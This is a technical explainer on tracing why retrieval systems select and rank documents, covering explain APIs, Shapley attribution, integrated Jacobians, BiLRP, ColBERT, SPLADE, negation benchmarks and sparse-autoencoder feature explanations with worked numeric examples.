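Many search engines have a function, usually called "explain", that reports how they handled a document. It works best for keyword search. Elastic's *Explain a document match result* describes one that takes a query and a single document and reports why the document matches or doesn't. OpenSearch's *Explain API* gives the example of a search for "computer" among four documents, two of which contain the word. The function fully accounts for one matching document's BM25 score of 0.315 as the product of an IDF of 0.693 and a factor of 0.455 for how often the word occurs in a text of that length.

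For dense search, the report gives much less detail. An example in OpenSearch's *k-NN query explain*, written for version 3.1, shows that the search was approximate, that it compared embeddings by their dot product, and that the engine got the score of 88.4 by changing the sign of a raw score of −87.4 and adding 1. The report contains nothing about the meaning of the text, but it can still help with the trace. In another example, a filter had left only two documents, so the engine searched them exactly, which rules out an index miss. Older versions gave even less. A user posting as OSvince (2025) complained that in version 2.19.2 the explanation for the neural part of a query was just "within top k", which only restates that the document was selected.

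The Explain API also doesn't work with OpenSearch's search pipelines, which add processing steps to a search. An ordinary search can return explanations instead, but only for documents in its results. OpenSearch recommends requesting explanations sparingly in production because they take a lot of time and computing power.

Vector search in the MongoDB database comes closer to what the trace requires. An engineer can name particular documents, and the engine reports whether the search visited each one's embedding and what score it received. If the search visited the embedding but left it out of the results, the engine gives one of four reasons, including a filter and an uncompetitive score. It also indicates whether no path through the index leads to the embedding, in which case the approximate search can't find it. An engineer who already knows which document to ask about can therefore check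 filters, index misses and the cutoff in one step.

All these functions report only on steps inside the search engine, so they don't cover a reranker or prompt that runs in separate software. Explaining why the retriever gave X a low score requires the methods in the next two sections.

### When an agent writes the queries

An agent may run dozens of searches for one question, and the trace has to cover all of them. Suppose an agent handling the taxi question searches for "taxi expenses policy" and then "travel reimbursement limits", finds the general travel policy, and answers no. X comes 31st in the first search and 44th in the second. When the engineer tries "taxi after late shift", X comes second. X was omitted in large part because neither of the agent's queries mentioned late shifts.

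A search may also have returned X without the agent opening it, which can happen when the search returns only titles or writes its results to a file. Or the agent may have read X and left it out of its notes. The agent's action log usually shows which happened. To repeat the trace, the engineer should rerun the logged queries on the same index, because running the agent again may produce different queries.

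Agents make selection easier to explain in one respect. Their queries are in words, unlike embeddings, so a person can follow how the search narrowed or went astray. If the agent searches with an exact-match command such as grep, the complete explanation for each match is that the line contains the search string.

Many agents also write down why they are about to run a search. This text needs more caution than the query, which certainly influenced the results because the retriever received it. A sentence such as "I should check the travel policy next" may not describe what led the model to write the query. In the CORE system, however, the retriever receives the reasoning along with the query, so the reasoning affects the ranking even if it describes the agent's process poorly.

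### Whether a selected chunk changed the answer

If X did reach the prompt, the remaining question is whether it made any difference. Removing X and generating the answer again, as with Archer, is called a leave-one-out test. It is more precise to keep the original answer fixed and measure how much probability the generator assigns to it with X and without it. If v is that probability for a given set of chunks, then

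effect of X = v(all chunks) − v(all chunks except X)

Suppose, though, that X and another chunk, Y, both state the taxi rule, and that the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is in the prompt and 0.1 if neither is. Removing only X or only Y leaves the probability at 0.9, so the test gives each an effect of 0, although the answer depends on them.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging a chunk's effect over every order in which one could add the chunks to the prompt. In half the orders X comes before Y and raises the probability by 0.8, and in the other half it adds nothing. X therefore gets 0.4, as does Y, and together they account for the full difference of 0.8. For n chunks the formula is

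φ(X) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with X) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other chunks, |S| is the number of chunks in the set, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those chunks come before X. The cost grows quickly, since ten chunks already have 1,024 possible subsets.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, used an approximation that needs at most 100 subsets for ten documents. They tested two retrievers with three generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 400 questions from three datasets. For each question, they compared the retriever's ranking of ten documents with the documents' influence on the answer. A few documents scored high on influence and the rest scored near zero.

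Randl and colleagues found that a document's influence on the answer often had little to do with its retrieval rank. Depending on the models and the dataset, the retriever's top document was not among the three most influential for between 16% and 77.5% of questions. If rank and influence were unrelated, the figure would be about 70%, so in the worst combinations the retriever's first choice was no more likely to be among those three than a document picked at random from the ten retrieved. They used fairly small generators and short documents, averaging 50 to 90 words, and didn't test systems with rerankers or agents.

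Experiments by Naveed and colleagues show how much redundancy matters. In 60 runs, they removed the chunks containing the evidence from the retriever's results. Judges found the retriever at fault in 50 of these runs, 49 of which ended in a wrong answer. In 30 other runs, the researchers pushed one of several evidence chunks below the reranker's cutoff. Only nine of these runs showed a fault at the reranker, though all nine gave wrong answers. The researchers had favoured runs in which the fault took effect, so losing one such chunk probably matters even less often in ordinary use.

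### Why attribution and citations don't explain selection

*Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses the term "contributive attribution" for methods that score each source by how much it contributed to the output. In a system that searches once, the retriever and reranker finish before the generator produces its first word, so this score can't explain why a source was selected. In the deposit case, the answer probably rested on Archer, where the landlord kept the money, but the system would still have selected Archer if the generator had not used it. Cole, which the lawyer most needed to know about, gets no attribution score because it never reached the prompt.

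Citations are even weaker evidence, because the generator writes them as it writes the rest of the answer. Randl and colleagues note that they don't necessarily reflect the sources it used. Training can also affect them. In *Rethinking the Reranker*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewarded their generator partly for the number of documents it cited. It earned 1 point for hitting a target number, half a point for missing it by one, and nothing otherwise. This seems to have helped, since average accuracy on three question sets was 44.2% with the citation reward and 42.7% without it. But that part of the reward didn't depend on whether the cited documents had influenced the answer, so the number of citations may reflect the target more than the evidence the generator used.

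With agents, selection and use are harder to separate because what the model takes from one chunk can affect its next query. An engineer can test this by removing a chunk from an early search's results and rerunning the agent from that point several times. If the later queries change consistently, the chunk helps explain what the system selected afterwards, though the test doesn't explain why the early search returned it.

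## Tracing a similarity score to words

When a trace ends at the retriever's score, the person asking will usually want to know which words produced it. A BM25 score can be broken down by word, but a dense retriever's score requires a separate analysis to work out what each word contributed. Another option is to use a retriever designed to compare individual words. Its scores are easier to interpret, but they don't explain the scores of the retriever it replaces.

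### Why a list of words is not enough

The simplest test is to remove a word from the chunk and compute the score again. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on a ranking model built from BERT, a language model that many retrievers also use. The ranking model's scores depended on only a few words in each document, often words from the query. The EXS system scores many altered copies of a document and fits a simple linear model to the scores. The linear model's weights show how much each word matters. Both methods need only the scores, so they work even when the embedding model runs on another company's servers.

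Attribution methods made for a single input give one number per word. In the parental-leave example, these numbers might show that "employees" raised chunk A's score without showing whether it matched "parental leave" or "contractors". The score is a product of two embeddings, so a word in the query affects it only in combination with words in the chunk. Opitz and colleagues conclude that single-input methods are not enough to explain such a score. The explanation has to be a table with a row for each query word and a column for each chunk word.

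Suppose we can divide each embedding in the example among the words of its text. To keep the table small, we count "parental leave" as one word and assume the remaining words contribute nothing.

| Text | Word | Share of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Query | parental leave | (0.70, 0.10, 0) |
| Query | contractors | (0.10, 0.50, 0) |
| A | parental leave | (0.85, 0.08, 0) |
| A | employees | (0.11, 0.20, 0) |
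| B | contractors | (0.08, 0.70, 0) |
| B | benefits | (0.20, 0.26, 0) |

The shares add up to the original embeddings, so the query's are still (0.8, 0.6, 0) in total. The dot product of each query word's share with each chunk word's share gives the table of word pairs:

| Query word | A: parental leave | A: employees | B: contractors | B: benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parental leave | 0.603 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.166 |
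| contractors | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.358 | 0.150 |

The four entries for A add up to its score of 0.936, and the four for B add up to 0.80. Rotating the axes would change every share but none of the dot products, so the table avoids the problem that made an embedding's individual numbers meaningless.

### Integrated Jacobians

A real embedding doesn't come divided into shares, because the network mixes the words over many layers. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, showed how to compute them. A Siamese encoder puts both texts through the same network, as most dense retrievers do. The calculation has five steps:

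1. Choose a neutral text to measure from. Möller and colleagues use padding tokens, the blanks that fill up short inputs, and take as many as the query has tokens.
2. Go from the neutral text to the query in N equal steps. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the halfway point is the average of two lists, though it corresponds to no readable text.
3. At each step, compute how fast every number in the embedding changes with every number in the input. This table of derivatives is a Jacobian, and its average over the steps is the integrated Jacobian.
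4. Multiply each average derivative by the distance between the neutral and the real value of its input number, and add up the results for each word. This gives the word's share of the embedding.
5. Do the same for the chunk, and take the dot products of the shares.

The interpolation is necessary because a derivative gives the rate of change at only one point. You can't work out how far a car travelled from its speed at the end of the journey, but you can from its average speed and the time it took. Similarly, averaging the derivatives along the interpolation and multiplying by the total change in input gives each word a share, and these shares add up to the full difference between the query's embedding and the neutral text's.

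That difference causes a complication. If q is the query, d the chunk, r and r′ their neutral texts and s the dot product, then

sum of the table = s(q, d) − s(q, r′) − s(r, d) + s(r, r′)

The table adds up to the score s(q, d) only if the other three terms cancel out. The exact version makes each of them zero by subtracting the neutral text's embedding from every embedding, which turns the neutral text's own embedding into a list of zeros. Cosine similarity would then require dividing by zero, so the exact version uses the dot product instead.

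Both changes alter the scores, and the model needs fine-tuning to adapt to them. In the best case, the correlation with human judgments of similarity fell only from 0.876 to 0.859. But the fine-tuned model is a different retriever, so an engineer who wants exact explanations must deploy it and embed the corpus again. Otherwise, the explanations describe a model that didn't make the selection.

Opitz and colleagues also describe an approximate version from 2024 that works on existing, unmodified models. They report that its results correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. However, the table is no longer guaranteed to add up to the score, so part of the score may not be assigned to any pair of words, and the error is harder to measure.

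Even the exact version needs enough steps to be accurate. Starting from a middle layer of the network instead of the input reduces the number of steps needed. In the best model that Möller and colleagues tested, the table for layer 9 was off by about 0.005 after 50 steps. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach an error of about 0.002, and for layers nearer the input the errors hadn't begun to settle after 2,500. By layer 9, however, a token's numbers already depend on the words around it. The choice of layer can also change the explanation. In one pair of sentences, the tables for layers 7 and 11 showed the word "poorly" lowering the score, but the table for the final output didn't.

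### BiLRP and the cost of a table

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, produce the same kind of table without interpolating. Their method, BiLRP, traces one number in the embedding back through the network to the words. At each layer, it divides the amount it is tracing among the units that fed into that layer, in proportion to what each contributed. It does this for every number in both embeddings, multiplies the two sets of results and adds up the products. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP for images.

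BiLRP needs no fine-tuning, but the values in its table add up only approximately to the score, because the network's built-in constants don't belong to any word. To check its accuracy, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT model to count the nouns shared by two sentences, so they knew which word pairs ought to matter. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, BiLRP's tables scored 0.81 against the correct ones, while simply comparing the model's token vectors with each other scored 0.67. This is encouraging, though matching nouns is much simpler than judging relevance.

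Both methods are slow because they need a separate backward pass through the network for each number in each embedding. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, a query and one chunk take 2,048 passes. Integrated Jacobians repeat these at every interpolation step, so 50 steps take 102,400 passes, although a graphics card can run many at once. Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes per pair for embeddings of 768 numbers on an older card with 12 gigabytes of memory. At the same rate, 1,024 numbers would take about two minutes and 40 seconds. An engineer can wait that long to explain a disputed result, but not for every search. The engineer also needs the model's parameters, which rules out embedding models available only as an online service.

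### Comparing the tables for A and B

To explain why the retriever preferred A to B, one can compare their tables row by row, since the rows are the same query words in both. The columns don't correspond, because the chunks contain different words.

| Query word | Total for A | Total for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| parental leave | 0.700 | 0.292 | +0.408 |
| contractors | 0.236 | 0.508 | −0.272 |
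| Total | 0.936 | 0.800 | +0.136 |

The stronger match for "parental leave" again decides the ranking. The columns also show that A got some credit for "employees", which refers to a different group of people from the one in the question.

An engineer can compute the last column by dividing up only the query, which halves the work for a first look. A query word's part of the score gap is the dot product of its share with the difference between the two chunks' embeddings, here (0.68, −0.68, 0). Dividing up the chunks is necessary only to find out which of their words were responsible.

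That second question is harder to answer when chunks differ in length. An eight-token query forms 800 word pairs with a 100-token chunk and 8,192 with a 1,024-token chunk. Many embedding models average their token vectors, so each token in the longer chunk tends to contribute less to the score. The longer chunk may therefore score higher through thousands of small contributions even if the shorter one has all the strongest pairs. Displaying only the strongest pairs would then suggest that the shorter chunk scored higher.

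Möller and colleagues found that such displays can be unreliable even for single sentences. The top 5% of word pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because later pairs often cancelled earlier ones. To bring the deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the pairs. Row totals avoid this problem because they include every pair. Adding up the columns by sentence also helps, since a few sentences are easier to compare than a thousand tokens. A remaining, subtler problem is that chunks of different lengths have different starting points, because each neutral text is as long as the text it stands for.

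### ColBERT and late interaction

Some retrievers keep a separate vector for every token and compare the tokens when the query arrives. This is called late interaction, and the best-known example is the model that Khattab and Zaharia introduced in *ColBERT* (2020). For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the chunk, and it adds up these best matches:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

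Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and dⱼ that of the j-th chunk token. With invented similarities for the main words of the example, and the best matches in bold, the calculation looks like this:

| Query token | A: employees | A: parental | A: leave | B: contractors | B: benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parental | 0.30 | **0.95** | 0.55 | 0.25 | **0.40** |
| leave | 0.35 | 0.60 | **0.95** | 0.25 | **0.55** |
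| contractors | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.95** | 0.40 |

A scores 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.60 = 2.50, and B scores 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.90. The gap of 0.60 consists of +0.55 for "parental", +0.40 for "leave" and −0.35 for "contractors". The retriever used these same numbers to rank the chunks, so no derivatives are necessary. However, a longer chunk has more candidates for each best match, so it can score higher without being more relevant.

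Late interaction needs more storage because it keeps a vector for every token. *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) examined a variant with 128 numbers per token, or 64,000 for a 500-token chunk, where an ordinary dense retriever might store 768. Engineers can save space by deleting some of the token vectors. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) cites results suggesting that an index can lose up to 30% of them without a significant drop in performance. An explanation of such a system has to use the reduced index, because a deleted token can't have been the best match.

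### When a token's vector contains its context

The main objection to using such a table as an explanation is that a token's final vector includes information from the surrounding words, so an alignment between two tokens doesn't prove that those two words themselves produced the match. Opitz and colleagues warn that these alignments can be deceptive.

Formal and colleagues found that in the query "the symptoms of shingles", the word "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents, probably because the vector for "of" had absorbed the name of the disease from the next word. They also found that in "when did family feud come out?", a question about a television show, "come" matched words outside the query 97% of the time, including "july" and "released".

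The problem seems much smaller for rare words. Formal and colleagues found that a rare word's vectors point in nearly the same direction wherever the word occurs, and that ColBERT relies more on exact matches for such words. In a query about left ventricular hypertrophy, a heart condition, an exact match for "hypertrophy" counted far more than one for "of". Most vectors evidently stay close to the word they came from. *ColBERTv2* (2021) sorted nearly 600 million of the original ColBERT's token vectors into about 262,000 clusters, and roughly 90% of the clusters contained no more than 16 different tokens, against fewer than half when the vectors were random.

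An alignment between two occurrences of "hypertrophy" is therefore fairly good evidence, while one that starts from "of" is very weak evidence. If a doubtful alignment matters, one can change a neighbouring word and check whether the aligned words still match. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP can avoid the problem by tracing the score all the way back to the input, though attributions can provably mislead too.

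### Learned sparse retrieval

Learned sparse models, of which SPLADE is the best known, go back to something like a keyword index. They give each text a weight for every term in a fixed vocabulary, and most of the weights are zero. A language model sets the weights and can include terms that don't occur in the text, so a chunk about "freelancers" can match a query about "contractors". The score is

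score(q, d) = Σₜ w(t, q) × w(t, d)

where w(t, q) and w(t, d) are the weights of term t in the query and the chunk. With invented weights, the example becomes:

| Term | Weight in query | Weight in A | Weight in B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parental | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.10 | 0 |
| leave | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| contractor | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| Total | | | | 4.26 | 3.36 |

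This is as easy to read as a BM25 score, and it accounts for the whole gap of 0.90. But the table doesn't explain why the model gave A some weight for "contractor" when A mentions only employees. Explaining that would require tracing the weight back through the language model, though a single weight needs only an ordinary attribution, not a table of pairs.

### What the tables reveal

Vasileiou and Eberle used BiLRP to study whole collections of sentence pairs and found that models often judge similarity by rather simple matching. In a BERT model that averaged its token vectors and was not trained on similarity, the largest contribution came from matching the end-of-sentence markers in the two sentences, regardless of what the sentences meant. A model trained on similarity relied much less on these markers and mostly on noun-noun and noun-verb pairs.

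On biomedical texts, two of the three models Vasileiou and Eberle studied mainly matched identical or closely related words, such as "cancer" with "cancers". This worked well for similar sentences, but all three models did worse on dissimilar ones, which may share vocabulary but differ in meaning. The two researchers suggest that detecting such differences may require more complex strategies, such as recognising negation.

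A negation is often one short word, so two chunks that contradict each other can have almost identical tables. "The scheme covers contractors" and "The scheme does not cover contractors" contain the same important nouns. The second scores lower for a question about who is covered only if "not" changes the vectors enough. It sometimes does, as in an example from Möller and colleagues where the model matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

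### Negation in current retrievers

The standard test, NevIR, consists of pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A retriever gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct document for both queries. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, but a retriever that ignores the negation prefers the same document both times and always fails. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. Their results include:

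| Type | Model | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Learned sparse | SPLADE-v3 | 9.9% |
| Late interaction | ColBERTv2 | 12.8% |
| Dense | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Dense | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reranker | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model that orders the documents | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The retrievers that are easiest to explain did worst, while the models that read the query and the documents together did much better. A readable score shows what the retriever matched, but the match can still be poor.

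Experiments from 2026 show that the weakness persists in newer dense retrievers. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents to contradict one of their original claims, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56% of the pairs they compared, and a Jina v5 model did so in 52%. The typical gap between the two scores was about 0.01. BM25 scored the original higher in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those with the smallest edits.

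The queries were broad topics, so neither version was the right answer, and a good retriever might reasonably have returned both. BM25 doesn't account for negation either, and probably favoured the originals because the edits removed or diluted words from the query. Two people checked a sample of the edited documents, and one judged that only 58% had stopped supporting the original claim. The experiment still shows that, in these dense retrievers, contradicting a claim hardly changes a document's score.

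Queries that exclude something give a more direct test. Naming the unwanted subject apparently helps to retrieve the document about it. Kim, Myung and Han (2026) used 3,452 such queries in *E-SENS*, including one asking for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". With four embedding models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 series, the excluded document appeared in the first five results for 73% to 89% of queries, and the right document appeared there for about 94%.

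Kim and colleagues tested a remedy that fits this explanation. They had a language model write a short query for the excluded topic, scored each document against it, and subtracted a fraction of that score from the document's original score. When the fraction was 0.3, the excluded document's share of top-five appearances fell from 89% to 54% for OpenAI's larger model, and the right document appeared almost as often as before.

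The embeddings do seem to contain some information about negation. *NSFL* (2026) describes a test on NevIR that doubles a document's score for the negated query and subtracts its score for the same query without the negation. This exaggerates the difference the negation made, and it improved the result for pairs by 19% to 25%. If the embeddings had ignored the negation completely, the two scores would have been equal and the calculation would have changed nothing.

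A reranker corrects many of these errors. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the NevIR documents with a combination of dense, learned sparse and BM25 retrieval, which got 10.8% of pairs right. After the language model Qwen3-14B graded the first 20 results from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 59.0%. These results can't be compared with the table above because the set-up differs too much from the standard test.

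For 27% of the queries, the language model gave both documents the same grade, and the original retrieval scores decided their order. These ties accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. To explain the order of two tied documents, an engineer has to check the retrieval scores, even though the reranker ran last.

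## Breaking the similarity score into named concepts

A table of word pairs divides a score into small pieces. If a query contains "womb" and a chunk contains "uterus" and "pregnancy", the match spreads over several entries, and the reader has to notice that they concern the same subject. A list of concepts would be shorter and closer to the reasons people give. In the parental-leave example, two concepts were enough to explain why A outscored B, but only because the numbers in the invented embeddings had known meanings.

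A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover such concepts from a real embedding. It rewrites the embedding as a code with thousands of positions, called features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers more often use SAEs to study the inside of language models. *Latent Terms* (2026) explains that they train these SAEs on the activations for individual tokens. To explain a retriever, they instead train an SAE on the finished embeddings of whole queries and chunks.

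### How an SAE rewrites an embedding

Rotating the axes in the parental-leave example turned A's embedding into (0.936, −0.352, 0), in which no single number represents a topic. But the topics still correspond to directions, parental leave to (0.8, −0.6, 0) and contractors to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot products of A's embedding with these directions are 0.96 and 0.28, the same two numbers A had before the rotation. Anyone who knows the directions can therefore still divide the score by topic.

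An SAE has to find the directions from the embeddings alone. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, describe a typical design, which they built at the health-technology company Doctolib to explain medical searches. For an embedding x, it computes

u = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

z = TopK(u)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts b_pre, which starts out as a kind of average embedding, and computes one value for each feature. The TopK step keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The last line is the decoder, which produces x̂, an approximation of the original embedding. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average of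 ‖x − x̂‖² over many queries and documents.

In their main example, the embeddings have 1,024 numbers and the SAE has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active for any text. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for using more features than numbers. An embedding model has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is spread over many numbers and each number helps represent many concepts. The model can do this because a typical text involves only a few of the concepts.

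The limit on active features also removes most of the freedom to rotate the axes. Rotating an embedding leaves it just as good for retrieval, but rotating a sparse code would make many of its zeros nonzero and break the limit. Because only 64 features can be used to rebuild each embedding, training favours directions that recur as units across many texts. The loss doesn't require these directions to match concepts that a person would recognise, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they do.

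### Keeping the ranking

A small reconstruction error can still change a ranking. Even documents that contradict each other can have almost the same score, so a slight error in either embedding could swap them. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore added a second loss. It turns a query's similarity scores into shares that add up to 1, as contrastive training does, and compares the shares P from the original embeddings with the shares P̂ from the rebuilt ones:

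loss = Σ P(q, d) × log [ P(q, d) / P̂(q, d) ]

If the original embeddings gave three documents shares of 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04, this loss would be zero only if the rebuilt embeddings gave them the same shares.

Kang and colleagues tested the result on MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions and passages. They measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. The original embeddings, from the BGE model, had an MRR of 0.361. Searching with codes of 128 active features gave an MRR of 0.331 with the added loss and 0.276 without it.

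Bouchacourt and Brison chose a different second term. They minimise

loss = reconstruction loss + λ × contrastive loss

where the contrastive loss has the same form as in a retriever's training but compares sparse codes, and λ sets how much it counts. They used relevance labels because the training data of their embedding models is undocumented, so they couldn't assume that the original rankings were good on medical texts.

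The loss that Kang and colleagues use trains the SAE to match the original retriever's ranking, including its mistakes, as an explanation of that retriever requires. A loss based on relevance labels should produce a better search tool, but it makes the SAE less faithful to the retriever that made the original selection.

Using more active features makes the SAE's copy of the retriever more accurate, but it also makes the concepts harder to interpret. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs on 8.8 million passages embedded by a retriever called SimLM. The rebuilt embeddings kept 80% of SimLM's MRR with 32 active features and 90% with 128. To test interpretability, they showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't activate it, and asked for the odd one out. The model was right 86% of the time with 32 active features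 and 76% with 128, compared with 10% for guessing.

### How features get their names

Training an SAE produces features that have numbers but no names. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on the abstracts of over 420,000 papers in astronomy and computer science, then used two language models to label the features and test the labels. The Interpreter reads the five abstracts that activate a feature most strongly, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a label. The Predictor receives only the label and a new abstract, and estimates whether the feature is active. The correlation between these estimates and the feature's actual activity indicates how well the label fits. The median correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the SAE.

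Some labels are strange. Kang and colleagues used a program to find the words that activate each feature and a language model to interpret them. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, the strongest features included "cost, pricing, expenses, rates, income" and also "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The second feature apparently mixes two meanings of "court". It may have been active for the passage, but a client told that the system selected the passage partly for its connection with tennis would have good reason to distrust the explanation.

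Concepts also depend on the size of the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues found that features in a small SAE tend to split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Even within one SAE, a broad feature can exist alongside several narrower ones on the same subject. Two engineers who train SAEs of different sizes on the same embeddings may therefore give different lists of reasons for the same selection, and both lists could be correct.

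Bouchacourt and Brison trained their SAE on CURE, a collection of clinical questions with 244,600 passages from biomedical literature. They tested their labels much as O'Neill and colleagues did, using a small medical language model as both Interpreter and Predictor. The average correlation was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five medical collections not used in training.

A correlation of 0.44 is modest. If a feature was among the 20 strongest in one text and inactive in another, the Predictor would rank the two texts correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lists of each feature's most characteristic words did almost exactly as well as the written descriptions. Still, the SAE's features are much easier to describe than the original embedding's individual numbers, for which the correlation was only 0.21.

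Five clinicians did far better. They read descriptions and passages for 30 features and judged whether each feature was active. Their averaged judgments correlated at 0.81 with the truth and were right for 27 of the 30. But Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn these features from the 60 with the best scores, out of more than 2,000 that the language model had scored. The clinicians' results therefore show that the best descriptions work well, but are weak evidence of how well an ordinary one works.

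Park and colleagues tested whether feature descriptions help people predict a ranking. They gave annotators a query, two passages and the active features of each text, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. The annotators were right at least 90% of the time. In most cases they could have guessed by choosing the more relevant passage. That strategy would have failed when the irrelevant passage was in SimLM's first 1,000 results and the relevant one was not, yet the annotators were still right 92% of the time in those cases. The descriptions probably helped them, although telling the fifth result from the sixth may be much harder.

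### Why one passage on kidney stones beat another

Named features can be used to explain why one passage ranked above another. Bouchacourt and Brison give the example "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" Passage A, which their SAE ranked first, reports that kidney stones reduce quality of life and that repeated episodes reduce it further. Passage B, ranked sixth, describes a questionnaire for patients with a different disease, a few of whom had also been treated for kidney stones. CURE's labels mark A as highly relevant and B as not relevant.

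This table shows the four features that most separate the two passages. Each code has length 1, so the cosine similarity is the query's value times the passage's value for each feature, summed over all features.

| Feature | Query | A | B | Adds to A | Adds to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.184 | +0.114 |
| kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.171 | +0.073 |
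| kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.020 | 0.069 | −0.049 |
| pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 | +0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.594 | 0.424 | +0.170 |

(Differences of 0.001 are due to rounding.)

A ranked first mainly because it matched "quality of life" and "kidney stones" more strongly, which outweighed B's stronger match with the broader topic of kidney disease. The four features in the table supply 77% of A's score and 76% of B's, which puts the full scores at about 0.77 and 0.56. These features account for roughly four-fifths of the gap between them.

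The "kidney stones" row shows the advantage over matching words. Passage A uses "stones" and the medical term "urolithiasis" but never the phrase "kidney stones". Passage B uses the phrase three times but has the lower value. The "pandemic impact" row is less convincing, since neither the query nor passage A mentions a pandemic. Perhaps the feature responds to anything that disrupts people's lives, and the language model based its label on texts that happened to be about a pandemic.

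### Why the right passage came 23rd

Bouchacourt and Brison's second case is a failure. The query asks which laboratory tests newborns need, and how often, while taking oral retinoids, a group of drugs for skin conditions. The answer is in a review of 45 cases of harlequin ichthyosis, a severe skin disorder present from birth. The review recommends testing blood fats and liver function at the start, after one month, and every three months after that. The SAE ranked this passage 23rd, below a fourth-place passage about laboratory monitoring of acne patients that doesn't mention infants.

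| Feature | Query | Acne passage | Answer passage | Acne minus answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0 | +0.056 |
| retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.248 | +0.051 |
| surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0 | +0.050 |
| infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0.109 | −0.044 |
| Total | | | | +0.114 |

The answer passage describes laboratory monitoring without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and most of it concerns survival. Its values for "laboratory" and "surveillance" are both zero. Only "infant health" favours it, and the other three features outweigh this. As in the parental-leave example, a text about the wrong people scored higher.

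The TopK step sets every feature outside the largest 64 to zero, so the embedding may have contained some trace of laboratory monitoring even where this table shows a zero. An engineer could check by looking at u, the values before the TopK step.

The table also exaggerates the acne passage's lead. The four features shown supply 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the answer passage's, so the full scores are about 0.48 and 0.41. The real gap is about 0.08, less than the table's total of 0.114. Together, the missing features must have favoured the answer passage by roughly 0.04, about as much as "infant health" did. A row summing all other features would prevent this misunderstanding.

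### When the SAE explains a different retriever

Bouchacourt and Brison ranked these passages by comparing their SAE codes. If a hospital searched its documents the same way, the tables would explain its scores exactly. But if it searched with the original BGE embeddings and used the SAE only for explanations, the tables would explain a substitute for its retriever. The exact version of integrated Jacobians has a similar problem because it requires a fine-tuned model.

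The difference between the two scores is easy to see if we leave out b_pre and the scaling to length 1. Let w_i be the direction of feature i, and let z_i(q) and z_i(d) be its values for the query and the document. The dot product of the original embeddings is then

q · d = Σ_i Σ_j z_i(q) z_j(d) (w_i · w_j) + error

where the error comes from the parts of the embeddings that the SAE failed to rebuild. Comparing codes keeps only the terms in which i and j are the same feature. The other terms would vanish if all the directions were at right angles, but 3,072 directions can't all be at right angles in a space of 1,024 dimensions. In the original retriever, "kidney stones" in the query can therefore raise a document's score through "kidney disease" in the document. The table of features has no entry for that.

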